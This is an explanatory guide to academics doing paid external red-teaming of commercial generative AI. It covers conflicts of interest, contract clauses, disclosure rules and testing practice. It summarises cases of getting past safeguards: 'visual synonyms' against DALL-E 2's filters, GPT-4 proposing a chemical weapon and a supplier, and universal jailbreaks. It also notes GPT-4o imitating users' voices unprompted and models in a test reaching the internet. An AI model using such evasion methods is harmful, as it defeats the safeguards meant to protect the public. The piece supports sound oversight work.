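# Academics as paid red-teamers of commercial generative AI: how the work is done and how to judge its independence

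## What academic red-teaming of commercial AI systems is

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately probing it for harmful outputs, dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech on request) do much of this themselves. Since 2022, some have also hired outsiders, known as external red-teamers, to test their systems, and a fair number of these have been academics. An academic usually works as a consultant, on a paid, time-limited contract with the developer that is separate from the university post and includes a confidentiality agreement. Some later publish research about the same system. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began using external red-teamers with its image generator DALL-E 2 and has described its methods in some detail.

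*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for the United States. Computer security adopted it to mean thinking like an attacker to find a system's weaknesses, and AI developers then broadened it much further. An intruder either gets into a network or doesn't, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot has failed when it repeats a stereotype, invents a citation or explains how to make a nerve agent. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, most of them at private companies, and found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, who should take part or what the organisers should disclose afterwards. They consider red-teaming useful, but write that offering it as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

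### What a tester does

An image generator turns a written description into a picture, so its testers write descriptions meant to get past the filters. Testers of DALL-E 2 found that they could get around its defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", which are requests for something innocent that looks like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

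Red-teamers test a text model by conversing with it. For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen people who had tested GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, asked it questions in English and Farsi and found more made-up names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University tried to get the model to talk him into conversion therapy, sometimes posing as a religious person or a Southerner, and failed. OpenAI also learned from his failure, which showed that one safeguard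 held against a knowledgeable tester.

Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours testing over several months. Ten of the fourteen people on Murgia's list were affiliated with a university or college, from full professors to doctoral students. The other four were a Nairobi lawyer, a start-up founder, a think-tank fellow and the head of a small non-profit.

### Why a company looks outside

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper by OpenAI staff (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), gives four purposes for using outside testers, even though the company's own testers know the model better than any outsider could.

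- **Discovery of novel risks.** New abilities bring problems that nobody has thought to test for. When OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model speech, red-teaming turned up cases in which the model, unprompted, answered in an imitation of the user's own voice.
- **Stress testing of mitigations.** Testers look for inputs that defeat the safeguards, as the visual synonyms did.
- **Domain expertise.** Some outputs only a specialist can judge. Scientists helped to assess how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and other campaigns need people who know a region's politics, or law, or medicine.
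- **Independent assessment.** Outside experts contribute to the company's judgement of risk, which the white paper's authors expect to strengthen trust "by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest".

Independent assessment is the only one of these purposes that requires testers to be independent of the company. A company can find new risks, test its safeguards and draw on expertise with its own staff, since a chemist on OpenAI's payroll would recognise a nerve agent just as well as a chemist from Rochester. Trust depends on the terms under which outsiders work, and a company can't earn it just by recruiting academics.

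The choice of external testers only partly determines which risks get attention. OpenAI's own teams generally set the first priorities because they see the early results, and the testers then narrow or widen those priorities.

### From 23 researchers to four organisations

According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments for earlier models but began external red-teaming proper in February 2022, when it invited 23 outside researchers to test DALL-E 2 before release. The researchers also advised the company on how widely to release the model.

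OpenAI ran a larger red-teaming effort for GPT-4. It began recruiting in August 2022, when the model finished training, and engaged more than 50 experts in fields from chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk to law, education and healthcare. OpenAI reported this in its *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI acknowledged there that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that choosing people for their past research probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. One tester, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo, came from Africa.

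In September 2023 OpenAI tried to replace one-off invitations with a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network. In an open call, OpenAI (2023) invited experts in fields from anthropology to steganography (hiding messages), with or without experience of AI. It said it would call on members as projects came up, perhaps for as little as five hours a year. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them "in the near future", but its page still showed them as closed in June 2026.

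The largest group of red-teamers tested GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked from early March to late June 2024 in four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 testers, starting on unfinished versions of the model and ending with the real iPhone app.

By 2026 OpenAI was counting its red-teamers by organisation. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that "four private red teaming organizations" tested the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 models, released that July, for more than a month. They looked for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. According to the card, OpenAI relies on firms with which it has long-standing relationships because they already know its rules and safeguards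 and don't have to start from scratch with every model. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of specialised-chip time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

The pattern is similar for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names two specialist companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, among the outside evaluators. Gray Swan tests resistance to adversarial attacks, and Irregular measured how well the model could break into software and hardware. OpenAI involved individual scientists differently, inviting 25 of them, including virologists and synthetic biologists, to a two-day workshop on how someone might misuse future models to make biological weapons.

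OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2 to a limited number of trusted users and opened it more widely as a beta in July 2022. Outside experts also tested its successor before its release the next year, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023). OpenAI developed its later image generators from GPT-4o instead. For one of these, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes automated tests with hostile prompts and a bioweapons expert who checked whether certain pictures could help a novice. It reports no external red team comparable to the 23 researchers OpenAI had invited earlier, though outsiders may still have tested the system.

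OpenAI's reports show a clear shift from individuals to specialist organisations, but it is harder to know whether fewer academics take part. A count of firms doesn't reveal who works for them, and Feffer and colleagues found that developers follow no common standard for reporting who did the testing. The early cohorts also included non-academics. The security company ControlPlane advertises that one of its people tested GPT-4o and three later OpenAI products. Still, the job has changed in a way that would favour specialists. Finding a universal jailbreak takes practice in attacking models, and a labour economist has no particular advantage at it. Ahmad and colleagues also saw the work getting harder for amateurs, because as models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

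### Neighbouring kinds of outside work

People use "red-teaming" loosely, and three other kinds of work often pass under the name or get mixed up with it.

The practice closest to red-teaming is expert probing, in which a specialist tries out a model and gives an opinion on what it can do, not necessarily attacking it. OpenAI recruited the GPT-4 experts to do both and to "generally provide feedback", and called all of this work red-teaming for convenience. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI conceded that the label could give false assurance and said that it was working on clearer terms. A professor who lists red-teaming GPT-4 on a web page may therefore have spent weeks trying to break its safeguards or a few hours asking it questions about economics. The biologists at the Astra workshop advised on threats and did neither kind of work.

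Third-party assessment differs from red-teaming in who owns the result. The assessor is an outside organisation that evaluates a model with its own methods and reports under its own name. For GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. For GPT-5.6, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards separately from the four private firms and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Such tests address questions that people might ask about any model, whereas a red-teamer's campaign addresses what the developer wants to know about a particular one. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one can make people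 share less about their weaknesses. OpenAI does not draw this distinction consistently. Ahmad and colleagues count independent assessment among the purposes of external red-teaming, but their conclusion lists third-party assessments as a separate tool. Evaluations like Irregular's fall between the two, because they use the evaluator's own tests but reach the public through the developer's system card.

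The third related activity is paid model training, in which experts write sample answers or grade the model's attempts, and the company trains the next version on the results. OpenAI lists "human trainers" among the sources of data for GPT-5.6. Training is meant to produce a better model, while red-teaming produces a record of the model's failures, but that record can also end up in training. OpenAI used GPT-4 testers' findings to retrain the model, and in some cases used insights from GPT-4o testers to generate artificial data. Academics who sign up to find faults may therefore also be helping to build the product. Some would be happy to do so, but others would want to know beforehand.

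### Conflict of interest and independence

Both sides benefit from an engagement. The company gets expertise that it doesn't employ and learns of embarrassing or dangerous faults before its customers do. It can also reuse the testers' material, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3 when it used their prompts as seeds for automated tests. Being able to say that outsiders have tested the model gives the company some credibility. The academic gets paid, sees a model months before colleagues do, and may change how a product used by millions of people behaves. The academic also gets ideas for papers and sometimes a public acknowledgement.

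Most of what the academic gains is also a conflict of interest, meaning a secondary interest, such as pay or access, that could influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. A tester with a conflict may or may not produce good findings. Having a conflict is different from lacking independence, which is the extent to which testers, rather than the company tested, control their selection, pay, access, scope and publication. For example, a professor who declines the fee has no financial conflict, but she has very little independence if the company chose her, set her questions and can stop her from publishing.

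OpenAI made "No conflicts of interest" a criterion for joining the Red Teaming Network, on the same page that promised to pay members. It presumably meant ties to other parties. But when a developer hires outsiders to offset its own interest in a good result, hiring them gives them an interest of their own.

That dependence has three sources, and they work differently.

Money is the obvious influence on testers' independence, but for the early testers it was probably the weakest. Most of the testers Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 for 10 to 40 hours of work. That is little money for a professor, though it means more to a doctoral student. The sums and the stakes must be quite different for a red-teaming company that hopes for a contract on every new model.

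Access is harder to replace than the fee, because only the developer can offer a model before its release. For a researcher who studies such models, an early look may matter far more than the money. Ahmad and colleagues list early access among the risks of the practice, under the heading "picking early winners", because it gives testers with research or business interests of their own a head start over everyone else. The developer can also stop offering access. OpenAI decided which members of its Red Teaming Network to call for each project, so a member who hoped for another call had some reason to stay agreeable.

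The third source is control of information. Members of the network worked under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid a tester to reveal specified information about the system or the work. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI said that results from the red-teaming period were under NDA or needed prior approval. It also said that it had the final say on what went into a system card, though it showed evaluators any summary of their work before release. Even if a tester takes no fee, wants no second invitation and reports every fault she finds, the public can still get a partial account, because the developer decides how much of her report to publish.

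## Agreeing the terms: recruitment, pay, confidentiality and university approval

An academic can negotiate the terms of an engagement before signing but has very little leverage afterwards. She must also follow her university's rules on outside work, and often those of the agency that funds her research. OpenAI has published a fair amount about what it offers testers and asks of them, but other developers may do things differently.

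### How companies choose testers

OpenAI asked people directly to test GPT-4. For the Red Teaming Network, it took applications and selected members on a rolling basis until the deadline. *Early access for safety testing* describes a separate OpenAI programme that let safety and security researchers apply to try its next models before release. Specialist firms now do more of this work, so an offer may also come from one of them. The academic then needs to find out which of the developer's terms the firm has passed on to her.

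Developers choose testers to suit the model. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI picks them based on what it doesn't yet know about a model and who might misuse it. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of the model acting on its own or seeking power. For DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to misleading and biased pictures. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise to do the testing itself.

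For its red-teaming network, OpenAI looked for people who had expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest, who spoke more than one language, and whose backgrounds and home countries would make the group more diverse. It also listed technical ability, but as "not required". An expert on a narrow subject who has never worked with AI therefore has a decent chance of being invited, and some bargaining power if few others could do the job.

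OpenAI also told applicants that it would emphasise new perspectives in later projects. That is a sensible way to run a pool of testers, but a member who hears nothing after a critical report can't tell whether the company is rotating its testers or avoiding her.

### Time, pay and the network's terms

OpenAI didn't publish a rate of pay for the network. Members could adjust their hours to their schedules, and they remained free to publish other research and take other opportunities. However, the network's projects were under NDAs, and OpenAI warned that they might stay confidential "for an indefinite period", so members couldn't necessarily publish what they found while testing.

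The GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed worked 10 to 40 hours at about $100 an hour, for a total of about $1,000 to $4,000. At that rate, the network's minimum of 5 to 10 hours a year would pay $500 to $1,000. These rates date from 2022, and a specialist invited today might reasonably ask for more.

Pay doesn't have to be money. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explains that it offers compensation to all the outside organisations that assess its models, either as direct payment or by covering the cost of using the models, for instance with credits. Some decline it on principle. OpenAI adds that it never makes payment contingent on the results. An individual tester should ask for the same promise in her own contract, along with payment for hours worked even if the company cancels the project. (Whether a fee influences what testers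 find is a separate matter from whether the contract ties the two together.)

### Telling the university

The university usually needs to know before the work starts. The University of Kentucky's *Annual COI Letter to Faculty 2025* requires full-time faculty to report all outside employment and consulting through an online portal before they begin, and to get prior approval for most kinds of outside professional work. Syracuse University's *3.42 Consulting During the Academic Year* requires written approval from the dean. An invitation to test a model due for release in a few weeks may leave little time for this, so an academic should ask her department about the procedure as soon as a company gets in touch.

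An academic who red-teams without pay may still be subject to her university's rules on outside work. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* counts professional advice in a faculty member's field as outside activity whether or not it is paid. Carnegie Mellon, where two of the GPT-4 testers worked, generally encourages outside professional work but expects people to disclose it under both its own rules and those of their research sponsors. Its *Guidance* separately lists any activity for a non-US entity, which would matter to someone testing a model from a French or Chinese developer.

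Limits on consulting time are unlikely to cause trouble. Syracuse normally allows an average of one day a week during the academic year, and Columbia University's *Faculty Consulting* allows up to 20 percent of working time, or one day in a five-day week. One eight-hour day a week over a 15-week semester comes to 120 hours, while the longest GPT-4 engagement took 40 hours over several months. But the limit covers all of a professor's consulting, so someone who already advises two companies might not have 40 hours left.

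The resources she uses for the testing matter as well. George Washington University's *Faculty Outside Teaching or Research Guidance* tells faculty not to use university staff, equipment or services for personal gain, except incidentally. Running thousands of test prompts through the department's computing cluster, or asking a research assistant to grade the answers, would probably not count as incidental use.

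#### Federal funding rules

US researchers with federal grants face a second set of rules. The eCFR's *Part 50—Policies of General Applicability* contains the conflict-of-interest rule for research funded by the Public Health Service, whose agencies include the National Institutes of Health. A researcher must tell her university about pay from a company if it exceeds $5,000 in twelve months and reasonably appears related to her university responsibilities. The National Science Foundation's policy, in its *Chapter IX*, exempts payments of up to $10,000 over twelve months. Both limits include the interests of the researcher's spouse and dependent children.

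At the GPT-4 rate of $100 an hour, the thresholds work out as follows.

| Hours in twelve months | Pay | Above the PHS threshold? | Above the NSF threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | No | No |
| 40 | $4,000 | No | No |
| 51 | $5,100 | Yes | No |
| 80 (two 40-hour projects) | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| 101 | $10,100 | Yes | Yes |

At $100 an hour, 50 hours of work pays $5,000, which reaches but doesn't exceed the PHS threshold, and 100 hours pays $10,000, which does the same for the NSF threshold. Someone who earns $200 an hour would reach both in half the time. A single engagement like those for GPT-4 pays less than either threshold, but a second within a year could bring the total above the PHS one.

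Researchers may have to disclose other benefits even when the fee is small. The PHS rule treats any equity in a privately held company as significant, however little it is worth. Researchers must also disclose company-paid travel related to their university work, so a trip to a workshop at the developer's office could be reportable even when the testing itself isn't. The rule is less clear about credits for using a model. It defines a financial interest as "anything of monetary value", so an academic who receives a large amount of credit should ask the university how to count it.

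The $10,000 figure could change because NSF is preparing a new version of the guide. NSF listed version 24-1 as current in August 2026, and a University of Kentucky copy of its policy has the same threshold. The draft of the new version was still open for comment in November 2026, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biological and biomedical societies that submitted comments. Anyone applying for a grant after the new version takes effect will need to check the figure again.

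Crossing a threshold doesn't forbid the work, but university officials must then decide whether the payment relates to the funded research and, if so, whether it could "directly and significantly affect" how the researcher designs, conducts or reports that research. They may well see no connection if the researcher is a biologist whose grant has nothing to do with AI. The connection is obvious for someone with a federal grant to evaluate chatbots, because her results could affect the developer's sales. The university could then require her to disclose the payment publicly, bring in an independent monitor, take her off part of the project or, in the extreme case, make her end the consultancy.

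A researcher on a US Public Health Service (PHS) grant has 30 days to report a new financial interest that crosses the disclosure threshold. If she doesn't report it and the university later decides it was a conflict, the university must review her past work on the grant for bias. An unreported fee of $6,000 could therefore cast doubt on research worth far more. The PHS rule applies to anyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the research, whatever their title, so it can include a doctoral student.

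For many red-teamers, the disclosure rule most likely to apply has no dollar threshold. Columbia advises its faculty that federal grant forms require them to disclose certain consulting alongside their other research support, including consulting that involves doing research and consulting that requires a person "to conceal or withhold information about the activity". Red-teaming under an NDA seems to fit the second description, and perhaps the first, even if it pays only $1,000.

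#### A case at Rutgers

Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert AI Trainer at OpenAI* gives a public example of such a disclosure. Nathan C. Walker, a member of the lab, worked as a paid consultant for OpenAI from April 2024 to July 2025, at the invitation of its Human Data Team. He provided expertise in First Amendment law, human rights and education for models including Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool. Walker did the work independently of Rutgers, which has no part in the contract, and the university's conflict-of-interest office evaluated his disclosure. The work was expert model training, not red-teaming, but the disclosure step would be the same for both.

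The lab reports that the role was unrelated to his responsibilities at Rutgers and created no conflict with its research, teaching or public scholarship. University offices often apply a narrow test for conflicts, so they may find none even when someone at an AI ethics lab works for an AI company. Under the federal rules, a conflict exists only if the interest could directly and significantly affect particular funded research. A journal editor or sceptical reader might care about any interest that could influence a judgement about OpenAI, so university clearance doesn't settle whether to declare the work in a paper.

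The lab's statement also omits the fee. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* similarly gives OpenAI no points on pay for the people who supply its human-generated data, because the company didn't disclose how it pays them. Still, Walker's page tells readers who hired him, for what and when, and that someone at Rutgers checked. Many academics could post something similar in ten minutes, if their contracts allow it.

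### The contract, clause by clause

In its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside parties that assess models before release. It describes the excerpts as illustrative and treats such assessments as different from red-teaming, so an individual red-teamer may receive other wording. The excerpts are still a good guide to what the company's lawyers want. They seem to come from at least two contracts, because some of the text refers to a "Supplier" and some to a "Researcher". An academic who receives the supplier wording can point out that OpenAI has already accepted the researcher wording, which is more generous.

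#### What the NDA covers

Under the supplier wording, the tester must keep confidential the contract's terms, her own work product, and anything she learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research. She may use this information only in her work for OpenAI.

Secrecy about the terms is an immediate problem because she may need to show the contract to her university. The researcher wording allows disclosures required by law or a court order, but not those required only by a university's consulting policy. She should ask for explicit permission to show the contract to the university, her funders and a lawyer. The company has little reason to refuse, although it may want them to keep the contents confidential. This is the most important change to request, because without it she may have to break either the contract or her employer's rules.

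She should also protect what she already knows. Both versions exempt information the tester already had, but only if she can prove she had it. A dated list of her existing prompts, datasets and methods, attached to the contract, would help. The researcher wording also exempts information developed independently by people who had no access to the confidential material, so a professor working alone can't use that exemption for an idea she has after testing starts.

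OpenAI may resist a narrower definition because a tester can't always tell which details of an unreleased model are sensitive. Safety is another reason, because publishing a newly found jailbreak, which Ahmad and colleagues call an information hazard, could help people misuse the model. The academic could accept secrecy about working attacks and ask for freedom to discuss general methods and conclusions.

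#### When confidentiality ends

The confidentiality obligation in the published supplier wording has no end date. In the researcher version, it lasts two years from disclosure, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. If the company considers most facts about its models to be trade secrets, the two-year limit could exclude much of what it discloses to researchers.

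Two years is a long time to keep findings confidential in this field. A two-year period covering something a GPT-4 tester learned in August 2022 would have run until August 2024, by which time OpenAI had finished the external red-teaming of GPT-4o. A tester should ask to be free to publish her general findings when the model is released, and specific attacks at a later date. The company may answer that a trick that works on one model could work on the next. This is a fair reason to delay publishing the exact prompts, but a much weaker reason to hide that the model gave worse answers in Farsi.

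#### Publication review

Publication review is a developer's right to read, delay or require changes to a tester's text before it is published. Under the supplier wording, a tester may use her work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI can therefore veto the use, and the excerpt sets no deadline for its decision and no limit on its grounds for refusal.

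OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites reports that three AI testing organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, published after such reviews. These examples show that outsiders do get approval, but not how often OpenAI refuses it or what it asks people to remove. An academic should ask for a fixed review period, perhaps 30 days, after which silence counts as consent. She should also ask for terms that let the company remove only confidential details and dangerous instructions, and comment on her conclusions but not change them. OpenAI might reasonably object that some faults take longer than 30 days to fix, in which case the contract could allow one extension.

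Testers can easily overlook the restriction on unreleased versions of a model. Under the supplier wording, a model's outputs are confidential if the model isn't public on the proposed publication date, and "versions and snapshots" count as models. Testers often work on unfinished versions that are never released to the public, so their results could remain confidential long after the finished product is released.

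A tester who wants to publish can repeat the tests on the public version. Under the researcher wording, results from a generally available version are exempt from confidentiality when they appear in non-commercial research, and the tester doesn't need OpenAI's approval to publish them. The supplier wording is less clear, because it requires approval for whatever the tester created or discovered as part of the job. An academic who plans to write about the model later should ask for the researcher version of this clause, and for a sentence confirming that she can study the public product like anyone else. What she saw earlier will probably help her know where to look, which may worry the company and is one reason other researchers find early access unfair.

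#### Ownership of prompts and results

Under the supplier wording, the tester either keeps the right to use her work product for research or OpenAI licenses that right back to her. OpenAI can only license back what it owns, so some contracts evidently give it ownership. The tester should try to keep ownership of the prompts and methods she brings with her and give the company a permanent licence to them. If OpenAI insists on owning everything, she at least needs a written right to use her own material in teaching and research.

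OpenAI has a commercial and technical reason to insist on owning testers' work. It turns their prompts into automated tests and may use their findings in training, and it won't want to ask permission every time. A broad licence would meet most of that need without transferring ownership.

The university may also have a claim to the work. UC Davis' *Areas to Avoid* warns that consulting close to a professor's own field can be hard to distinguish from university research, and that the university will claim inventions made outside permissible consulting. A professor who develops a jailbreaking method on a grant and then uses it for a developer could promise the same method to both the university and the developer. She should keep separate files and accounts for the two jobs and record which ideas came from each. Columbia recommends that its faculty attach a standard addendum to consulting contracts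 to keep them in line with university policy. Other academics should ask whether their universities have one.

#### Non-disparagement

A non-disparagement clause forbids the person who signs it from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and based only on public information. The excerpts OpenAI has published don't include one, but the unpublished parts might. An academic who studies AI should ask the company to delete any such clause, because it could stop her from reviewing a paper frankly, giving evidence to a legislature or answering a journalist.

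The NDA already protects the company's secrets, and the law already gives it a remedy for damaging falsehoods, so it has little need for a non-disparagement clause. It might still argue that criticism from a former tester carries special weight and could mislead people about a model that has since changed. If it won't drop the clause, the academic could offer to limit it to knowingly false statements. Anything broader would be hard to justify for someone whose job includes public criticism of AI systems.

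#### The right to name the engagement

A tester needs permission to state publicly that she worked for the company, which model she tested and when, and whether the company paid her. Without that permission, she may be unable to complete a journal's competing-interests statement honestly. The supplier wording makes the contract's terms, possibly including the fee, confidential and doesn't specify whether she may mention that the contract exists.

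Paid red-teamers can be publicly identified. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here*, for example, describes Andrew White as someone "paid by OpenAI" to try to make GPT-4 do something bad. But in the Future of Life Institute's survey, one developer said it preferred not to disclose which organisations it used. It may have had good reasons, such as keeping an unreleased product secret or protecting testers from harassment. Those reasons justify waiting until release or letting the testers choose, but they don't justify permanent secrecy.

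The academic should also consider how the company may use her name and her university's. She can ask to approve any description of her role, so that the company doesn't present a few hours of questions about economics as an endorsement of the product's safety. Her university may restrict the use of its own name. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *3.11 External and Internal Activities* bars faculty from using the university's name to imply that it sponsors their outside work. A statement that she acted in a personal capacity usually avoids that implication.

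#### Support for people who see harmful content

Red-teamers may spend hours reading or looking at material that most people would avoid, and they have to think like the people who would want it. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity, especially for members of marginalised groups, and say that mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent are crucial. They don't report what support OpenAI's testers have received.

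An academic should ask for a description of the likely content before she agrees, the right to stop or to refuse a category of material without losing pay for work already done, and access to counselling that continues after the contract ends. The need for support depends more on the content than on the hours, and someone testing for images of abuse needs more of it than someone testing for chemistry errors. A company may still object that contractors don't get employee benefits, or that a consultant on a 10-hour project hardly needs them. If it can't provide counselling itself, it could pay for sessions elsewhere.

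#### Indemnity and security

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses if a third party makes a claim against them. Testing can accidentally affect outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI reported that Irregular had been running hacking exercises that were meant to be offline, but a mistake in the test environment let the models reach the internet. A professor who connects a model to outside tools, as White did with GPT-4, could cause a similar but smaller accident.

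She should ask the company to authorise the planned tests in writing, to cover claims that arise from following its instructions, and to cap her liability, ideally at the amount of her fee. The supplier wording also requires her to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect confidential information. This is a demanding requirement for someone using a university laptop, so she should ask for a list of specific security measures or a company computer.

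A developer will probably refuse to cover carelessness or tests outside the agreed scope, which seems reasonable because it can't supervise what a consultant does at home. Expecting an individual to accept unlimited liability for $4,000 is less reasonable. Because the consultancy is separate from her university post, she should also find out before she signs whether she can rely on the university's lawyers and insurance.

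## Carrying out the tests: scope, access and evidence

After an academic signs the contract, the developer still makes most of the decisions that affect what she can find. OpenAI makes them in a fairly fixed order. It decides what it wants to know and whom to ask, picks the model versions testers will use, gives them an interface and instructions, and tells them how to record their findings.

### Setting the scope

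OpenAI's staff begin with threat modelling, or working out who might misuse a model and how. They look at early test results, past trouble with the company's content rules, and what customers will probably use the model for. Ahmad and colleagues recommend that each area of testing start from a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the sciences, testers might ask whether the model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper or more accurate, or makes it possible for people with less expertise. On bias, they might ask whether the model treats people differently by race or religion when used in hiring or credit decisions.

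The scope can change during testing. According to the system card at the end of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, tested those, adjusted the guess, and ran further rounds as it added safeguards.

The DALL-E 3 tests focused mainly on weapons, misleading pictures, sexual content and bias. OpenAI left out the use of other software and self-replication because it thought an image generator made little difference to those risks. That was probably sensible. It also cautioned that the exercise was meant to explore what DALL-E 3 could do, not to cover every risk or check whether the safeguards dealt with each one thoroughly. A system card may therefore not mention a problem because nobody looked for it.

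### The four levels of access

A finished chatbot is a model with several layers of safeguards. After the model learns to predict text, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a stage called post-training. The developer then adds safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block an answer before the user sees it. After release, the developer also monitors accounts and can suspend them. A tester may get the model with all of these layers, some of them or none.

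Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, which they present as examples and not a complete list.

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model, no safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, and the risk before any protection | How safe the product will be, or often the full extent of the model's abilities, because a model without post-training is hard to use |
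| Unreleased model, some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses what it should, and what post-training has added to its abilities | How safe the product will be |
| Unreleased model with safeguards inside and outside it | Whether filters and other outer layers work too | The effect of account monitoring and enforcement, which may still be missing |
| Released product | The whole system as customers get it, including any connected tools that are in scope | Problems in time to fix them before anyone uses the product |

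Testers and readers need to know which version produced a result and which safeguards were on. A model without safeguards may give a dangerous answer that the product would block. When the product refuses to answer, the model may still contain the dangerous information, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

The outside experts who tested GPT-4 used early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about 10 hours on the model, largely with a version that had no safety features, as Gaulkin reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). She could see how much it knew about niche security topics but could learn little about the version the public would get. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version in March 2023, the month of the release.

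Testers don't always learn more from a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI found that its experts struggled to draw relevant behaviour out of the GPT-4 base model, which had no post-training, so the system card compares two later versions instead.

According to OpenAI, testers of GPT-4o got more complete versions of the model over four phases. In the first, they could send text or speech and get one reply. In the second, they could also send images and hold longer conversations, with early safeguards in place. In the third, the safeguards were improved and the model could also produce images. In the last, testers spoke to near-final versions in the iPhone app and could show them video. This seems a better design than testing one version, because some faults appear only after several exchanges, and others only in the real app. But the four phases didn't cover access through the API, which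 other companies' software uses to reach the model. Outsiders were still testing that when OpenAI published the model's system card.

DALL-E 3's testers accessed the same model through both the API and ChatGPT, which in some cases had different safeguards and could give different results. A tester who reports that DALL-E 3 "produces" a certain kind of picture should therefore say which one she used.

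### What testers didn't get

WIRED reported in 2022 that DALL-E 2's outside testers had no access to its training data. Without the data, a tester can show that a system produces stereotyped images but usually can't find out why. For example, OpenAI tried filtering sexual content out of the training data, partly to protect women, but Vox reported that the model then generated fewer images of women in general. An outside tester could have noticed the drop but would have had trouble tracing it to the filter.

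Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access might help with other work, such as interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) and thorough attempts to bring out everything a model can do. They consider their four levels of access enough to assess the risks of releasing a product. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch bad outputs, but it leaves the company to explain them.

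Testers may also lack the tools that later make a model more useful or more dangerous. White connected GPT-4 to outside sources of information, but Gaulkin couldn't establish whether the weapons experts had access to such add-ons. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who tested GPT-4, told Murgia that the system was "frozen", meaning it had no memory and couldn't keep learning. He worried about what would happen if it got access to the internet. By the time her article appeared, OpenAI had launched plug-ins that let ChatGPT book and order things through other companies' services.

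### From prompt to record

OpenAI has given testers three main kinds of interface. The API suits people who can write software, because a program can send far more prompts than a person can type. The ordinary product lets testers experience the model as customers will. Specialised feedback platforms can display several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps because a model may give a different answer each time.

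The instructions typically describe the model and its existing safeguards, explain the interface, list the priority areas and specify how to document results. In exploratory work, testers can often try whatever they like. More structured projects give them particular topics, imagined attackers and a set format for presenting findings. Structure makes results easier to compare, but a company that hires a professor for her judgement loses some of that benefit if she spends all her time on prescribed tasks.

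Testers record the prompt and the output, or the whole conversation if the problem took several turns to appear. They assign the problem to a category, rate how serious it is (low, medium or high, or on a numbered scale) and explain the rating. A record of a made-up citation might consist of the question, the answer, the label "hallucination", a rating of medium, and a note that a student would struggle to spot the error.

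Two experts can easily disagree about severity, and without a note explaining the rating, nobody can tell whether they saw different risks or used the scale differently. The common elements that Ahmad and colleagues list don't include the number of attempts that turned up nothing. An academic should keep that count anyway, because ten harmful answers in 12 attempts is a very different finding from ten in 2,000.

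### What the testers found

Hannah Rose Kirk of Oxford University and Maarten Sap both tested DALL-E 2 and found stereotypes in its pictures of people. OpenAI's own document on the system's risks also included pictures of "lawyers" and "flight attendants" as examples of gender and racial bias.

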